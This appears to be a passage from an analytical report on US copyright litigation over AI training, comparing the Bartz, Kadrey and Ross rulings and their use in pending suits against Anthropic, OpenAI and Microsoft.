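Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta, because the authors had barely argued dilution. They did not mention it in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. One of their experts briefly cited reports of AI-generated books flooding Amazon, but the authors did not show that Llama could write such books or that those books competed with theirs. They also did not estimate how many sales they might lose, or how much of the loss would come from training on copyrighted books. A model trained only on older, copyright-free works might also produce competing novels,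 though perhaps worse ones. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on the authors' sales in the period shortly after Llama 3 came out.

Other critics thought Alsup had dismissed the issue too quickly. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* complains that he spent only about one page on the market effects of training. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* objects that he ruled before the parties had finished gathering evidence, particularly on harm to the books' value. But more evidence might not have helped, because Alsup rejected dilution as a matter of law. Chhabria would have sent the question to a jury if the plaintiffs in his case had produced any meaningful evidence.

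The main argument for Alsup's position is that copyright does not protect a genre or a style. Anyone may write a romance novel, so it seems odd to count competition from lawful romance novels as copyright harm. Meta argued that the fourth factor concerns the market for a specific work, not for works of the same type. It relied on *Sega v. Accolade*, in which the copier's own games competed with Sega's, and Alsup cited the same case. Chhabria replied that Accolade's games did not benefit from the creative expression in the code it copied, whereas training on the expression in books improved Llama's writing. Under this reasoning, the harm done by the new novels counts against the copying that made them possible, even if the novels are lawful.

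Proving that harm will be difficult, and the Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) argues that it would be almost impossible. A single author would struggle to show that her book made any difference to a model trained on millions of books. But the Supreme Court has told judges to consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, so she may be able to rely on the combined effect of copying many books. She would still need evidence that AI-generated books were taking sales from hers.

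Mass Law Blog suggests that collective or compulsory licensing might address such broad harm better than individual fair use rulings, if a remedy is needed. It also compares the theory to the circular argument about licence fees that Chhabria rejected. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an author who sells fewer books has lost income whether or not she was entitled to a licence fee.

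Bibas did not need to consider dilution because Ross was trying to replace Westlaw itself. Alsup's disagreement with Chhabria and the Office is therefore about the law, and different facts cannot explain it.

### How much does a pirated source matter?

Alsup judged Anthropic's pirated library separately from its model training. The Copyright Office proposed a more flexible rule, under which knowingly using pirated works "should weigh against fair use without being determinative". The Supreme Court has doubted whether a copier's bad faith matters. The Office replied that illegal access is more serious than using a work after its owner has refused permission, because owners have a right to control access even when someone wants to make fair use of the work.

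Chhabria thought the authors were assuming what they had to prove by calling the downloads piracy, since fair use determines whether copying is lawful. He expressly disagreed with Alsup about separating the downloads from the training, and held that Meta's downloads were transformative because their ultimate purpose was training. His example was a researcher who downloads books from a pirate library to write an article about pirate libraries. But he conceded that such a researcher would be less able than Meta to get the books elsewhere, the point that had troubled Alsup most.

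Chhabria treated the source as relevant. It could have counted against Meta if the downloads had helped the pirate sites, for example by bringing them advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of this. He also left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other users while downloading them.

The two California rulings differ partly because the facts differed. Anthropic kept pirated books for general use, whereas Chhabria found that all the Meta downloads the plaintiffs identified were ultimately for training. But the judges also disagreed about the law. Chhabria accepted downloading from pirate sites as a step towards training. Alsup doubted that any company could justify pirating books it could have bought, though his remarks on this did not decide his case.

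The two judges and the Copyright Office also disagreed about how much lost sales matter. Alsup treated each pirated copy in Anthropic's library as replacing one the company could have bought, and the Office likewise thought that building a training library from pirated books harms the market for access to them. Chhabria considered the loss of isolated sales to AI developers too small to outweigh such a transformative use.

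*Ross* adds little on this question because the company got its material through a contractor with access to Westlaw, not from a pirate site. Bibas thought a jury might find bad faith, since Ross had gone ahead after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. He did not need to decide, because Ross's commercial, competing use already counted against it.

### What the three sources share

Alsup, Bibas and the Copyright Office all treat fair use as a case-by-case question, and none holds that AI training is always lawful or always infringing. The Office expected the purpose of the use and its effect on the market to carry considerable weight, and Bibas considered them the two most important factors. Both factors favoured Anthropic on training and counted against Ross.

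## How the Bartz order is used in pending suits

Lawyers can still cite Judge Alsup's order, but no appeals court has reviewed it. The parties settled two months after he issued it, and the main arguments over it have moved to other suits. The litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 97 US copyright cases against AI companies on 27 March 2026 (*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States*, 2026).

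### What the settlement did to the order

Alsup has since retired (AP, 2026), and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each listed book before fees and costs. Owners had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 listed books by April, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The payment per book is four times the most common award in copyright cases, $750 per work. But the statute allows up to $150,000 per work, so a jury could in theory have awarded more than $72 billion. The judge thought a multi-billion-dollar verdict would also have carried risks for the authors, because courts have questioned whether damages on that scale are constitutional.

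The settlement compensates owners for piracy and does not license future training. It covers only registered books that Anthropic downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, so an owner whose book the company only bought and scanned receives nothing. Owners who stayed in the settlement gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying, including copying for training. They kept any claims over the output of Anthropic's models and over the company's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must also destroy its pirated copies of their books.

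In the settlement, Anthropic stated that it had not trained any commercially released model on either pirate collection. Alsup had found that its engineers trained models on parts of both. Both can be true only if Anthropic never released those models commercially, and this was never tested at trial.

The settlement also ended the usual means of appealing the fair use ruling. When the parties settled, Anthropic had a petition before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but it concerned Alsup's decision to let the authors sue on behalf of a class. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes three appeals filed by others since the final approval. Two are by law firms over fees, and one is by a class member who objects to the payouts, the fees and the exclusion of unregistered books. None of these appeals is about whether training is fair use.

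As Silicon Canals notes, the fair use ruling survives the settlement but binds nobody outside the case. Defendants can present it as a detailed decision on a full factual record. Plaintiffs can reply that the losing side never had the chance to challenge it on appeal.

*Kadrey v. Meta* had not reached an appeal court by July 2026 either. The law professor Contreras (2026) wrote that there was no early appeal of Judge Chhabria's fair use ruling and that a trial was due on other issues. The only appellate decision on AI training and fair use therefore favours a copyright owner, but the tool in that case generates no text.

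### What other judges have done with it

Chhabria was the first judge to reject part of *Bartz*. In his opinion for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he accused Alsup of "brushing aside" harm to the market, which Chhabria considered more important than the purpose of the copying.

Judge Margaret Garnett in New York declined to apply either ruling at an early stage of *Huckabee v. Bloomberg*. In that suit, a group of authors led by the former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee accused Bloomberg of training its model, BloombergGPT, on Books3, one of the pirate collections that Anthropic had used. Bloomberg asked her to dismiss the suit on fair use grounds. *Bloomberg Can't Nix Mike Huckabee's IP Suit Over AI Training* (Kim, 2025) reported that she refused in November 2025 because she could not decide the defence without "a robust factual record". *Courts Are Not Short-Circuiting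 AI Copyright Claims at the Pleading Stage*, by the law firm Thompson Coburn, notes that Alsup and Chhabria both ruled later in a case, after the parties had gathered evidence. Bloomberg can raise fair use again, but *Bartz* did not spare the company the cost of litigating until then.

In February 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* described a developing judicial consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, and sharp disagreement on other issues. This consensus was narrow because the 2025 rulings in the developers' favour came from two trial judges in one district.

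Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about pirated collections, among other issues. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) observes that other courts will have to choose between their methods. If a developer downloaded a million pirated books and trained on half of them, Alsup would judge the unused half separately, as a library, but Chhabria declined to make that separation in *Kadrey*.

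About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the *Bartz* settlement, including the novelist Laura Esquivel, have filed their own suits, according to Writer Beware. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) mentions separate suits by Carreyrou and Chicken Soup for the Soul and says others may follow. A judge in one of these cases could have to decide whether Anthropic can justify its pirated library, which Alsup had meant to send to trial, and would not have to follow Alsup's ruling on training.

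*Kadrey* could also produce a ruling on how developers obtain books, because Chhabria left open the claim about Meta's use of peer-to-peer networks, in which users exchange files directly. Neither side had asked for summary judgment on that claim, according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*.

### Concord v. Anthropic

Anthropic is relying on *Bartz* in a suit over song lyrics. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued in 2023, and the case is before Judge Eumi Lee, in the same federal district as *Bartz*. In March 2026 the publishers asked her to rule that Anthropic had infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers. Anthropic filed its own motion for summary judgment in April. The table sets out their arguments as summarised in PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule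 that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) and *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

| Issue | Music publishers | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of training | Anthropic trained Claude so that it could answer requests for lyrics | Training swept up the lyrics in web text, along with billions of other works, and is transformative |
| *Bartz* and *Kadrey* | They differ because the authors showed no infringing output | They support fair use |
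| Lyrics in Claude's answers | Claude produced the lyrics, distorted versions and new substitutes on request | The person who writes the prompt is the direct infringer, and the publishers' own agents prompted many of the examples |
| Filters | Anthropic added them only after the suit | Anthropic had long used them and later strengthened them |
| Market harm | AI-written lyrics flood streaming services and dilute the market for human songs | Universal told investors in March 2026 that it saw no sign of material royalty dilution |

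The publishers' strongest point comes from Alsup's order. He wrote that infringing output would have made *Bartz* a different case, and in assessing the amount copied he relied on the fact that none of the authors' text had reached the public. That reasoning does not apply if Claude gave users recognisable lyrics.

Anthropic can respond that Alsup assumed the models had memorised the books and still found the training fair. On this view, a court should judge training and output separately, and a song lyric in one of Claude's answers does not make the earlier training unlawful. The company also argues that users are responsible for the answers they request. The publishers have dropped their claims that Anthropic is liable for infringement by its users, so if Judge Lee accepts this argument, they may have no remaining claim based on the answers themselves. The answers could still count against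 Anthropic as evidence of what it trained Claude to do.

The publishers' agents wrote many of the prompts, which weakens the examples as evidence of how ordinary customers use Claude but does not show that Claude was unable to reproduce the songs. Universal's statement to investors is more damaging to the dilution claim, because Chhabria ruled against the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* for lack of evidence of market dilution. Alsup would have rejected the claim even with such evidence. Judge Lee is free to follow either judge.

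She heard the motions on 21 October 2026 but did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use, and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude might be too. At a second hearing on 30 October she was less patient with Anthropic, calling its fair use arguments "slippery" and complaining that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Those categories matter because a copied lyric could replace the original song, while a new lyric can compete with it only as any other song does. Her questions pointed in both directions, and a judge's questions are a poor guide to her decision in any case.

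Music publishers' second suit against Anthropic covers more than 20,000 songs and names the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a defendant. The publishers are seeking $3 billion over sheet music and songbooks, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a California federal judge dismissed the claims on 4 November 2026 but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. The dismissal does not decide the dispute over the 499 songs.

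### The OpenAI litigation in New York

The largest test of *Bartz* outside California is a group of suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The plaintiffs include book authors and news publishers, among them the New York Times, which sued in December 2023. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and seek damages for each article.

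Microsoft and OpenAI both sought summary judgment on 4 September 2026. Microsoft argued that training the model behind its Copilot assistant on books and news is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. OpenAI filed separate arguments against the Authors Guild and the New York Times, and lists them in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

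The defendants rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey* alongside older decisions on book search, image search and software. The Copyright Alliance, which opposes them, quotes them as arguing that fair use applies "for all the same reasons" as in the earlier cases. This argument depends on treating training as another way of copying works to analyse them, which courts have often allowed when the public does not receive the copied text.

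The news publishers replied on 23 October in a brief summarised in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They argue that the articles and the chatbots serve the same purpose, delivering news to readers. They also argue that *Warhol* required OpenAI and Microsoft to have a justification for copying, and that the companies had none because their own experts admitted that the models could have learned to generalise without news articles.

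That admission would matter little under *Bartz*, because Alsup assessed the need for books in bulk. It would matter more under Judge Bibas's reasoning in *Ross*, where the company lost partly because it had no need to copy. Judge Stein will have to decide whether the test is OpenAI's need for these particular articles or only for a very large amount of text.

The publishers also object to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot fetches web pages and draws on their text to answer a question. Alsup did not consider this practice, so a developer cannot rely on *Bartz* alone to defend it. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court in a brief supporting neither side that training the models was likely fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not.

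The Copyright Alliance filed a brief for the plaintiffs in October 2026. The group calls the defendants' reliance on *Bartz* and *Kadrey* "misplaced" and argues that *Warhol* significantly undermines the fair use decisions they cite. It also cites the Third Circuit's *Ross* ruling, and argues that training is not transformative and that even a transformative purpose would not settle the case. It wants the court to weigh the knowing use of pirated sources heavily against fair use.

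Alsup relied on *Warhol* himself, which weakens it as an answer to *Bartz*. But the publishers can use it to argue that a chatbot that summarises the news has much the same purpose as a newspaper, a comparison that would be harder to make for a novel. *Ross* similarly helps them, because the Third Circuit judged training by the product it served. Law360 reports that lawyers expect that reasoning to be tested in pending AI suits almost immediately. The defendants can reply that Ross built a direct rival to Westlaw, whereas ChatGPT has many uses besides news.

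None of these AI rulings binds Judge Stein, who has to follow the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. An older decision of that court, *Authors Guild v. Google*, allowed Google to scan whole books for a search tool, which helps OpenAI. Another, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, the source of the Copyright Office's test for lost licence fees, helps the publishers. The Copyright Alliance points to a growing licensing market that includes OpenAI's agreement with the news publisher Axel Springer and the Times's deal with Amazon. Those deals make it harder to claim that nobody could license news for AI, but they do not show that OpenAI could have licensed everything it used.

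OpenAI responded on 30 October by publishing excerpts from 20 briefs that support fair use. The filers included library associations, law professors and the US government. Rijo notes that OpenAI's post did not mention any briefs for the news publishers. The judge had not ruled by 2 November.

### The Justice Department's statement

The Justice Department filed a 20-page statement of interest in the OpenAI litigation on 1 September 2026. The government is not a party, but a federal statute lets it send lawyers to argue for US interests in a private suit. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, by the law professor Sag (2026), reports that the department applied Alsup's phrase "transformative—spectacularly so" to OpenAI's training on articles. According to Sag, the department also used Chhabria's examples of what people do with a language model, and argued that a court should judge training separately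 from any infringing output.

The department sided with Alsup in rejecting the market dilution theory and dismissed Chhabria's support for it as comments he had made "without the benefit of briefing". The Copyright Office disagrees with the department on this theory, so courts are getting conflicting advice from federal bodies. Judge Stein does not have to follow either.

Part of the department's case concerns industrial policy. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports its warning that paid licensing would put US AI companies "at a competitive disadvantage". That could be a reason for Congress to change the law, but it does not show that a given use leaves the market for a newspaper's articles unharmed. Sag mostly agrees with the department's statement and had made a similar argument about competition in a brief in *Ross*. He thinks the department should have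 explained more clearly that licensing cannot cover the billions of works that developers use.

Ross Intelligence told the Third Circuit about the Justice Department's statement while its appeal was pending. Thomson Reuters told the court on 10 September that the statement did not support Ross's fair use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The department was writing about large language models, not search tools like Ross's. Its view that copyright does not protect owners from competition as such was more useful to Ross, whose customers never received a headnote. The Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September.
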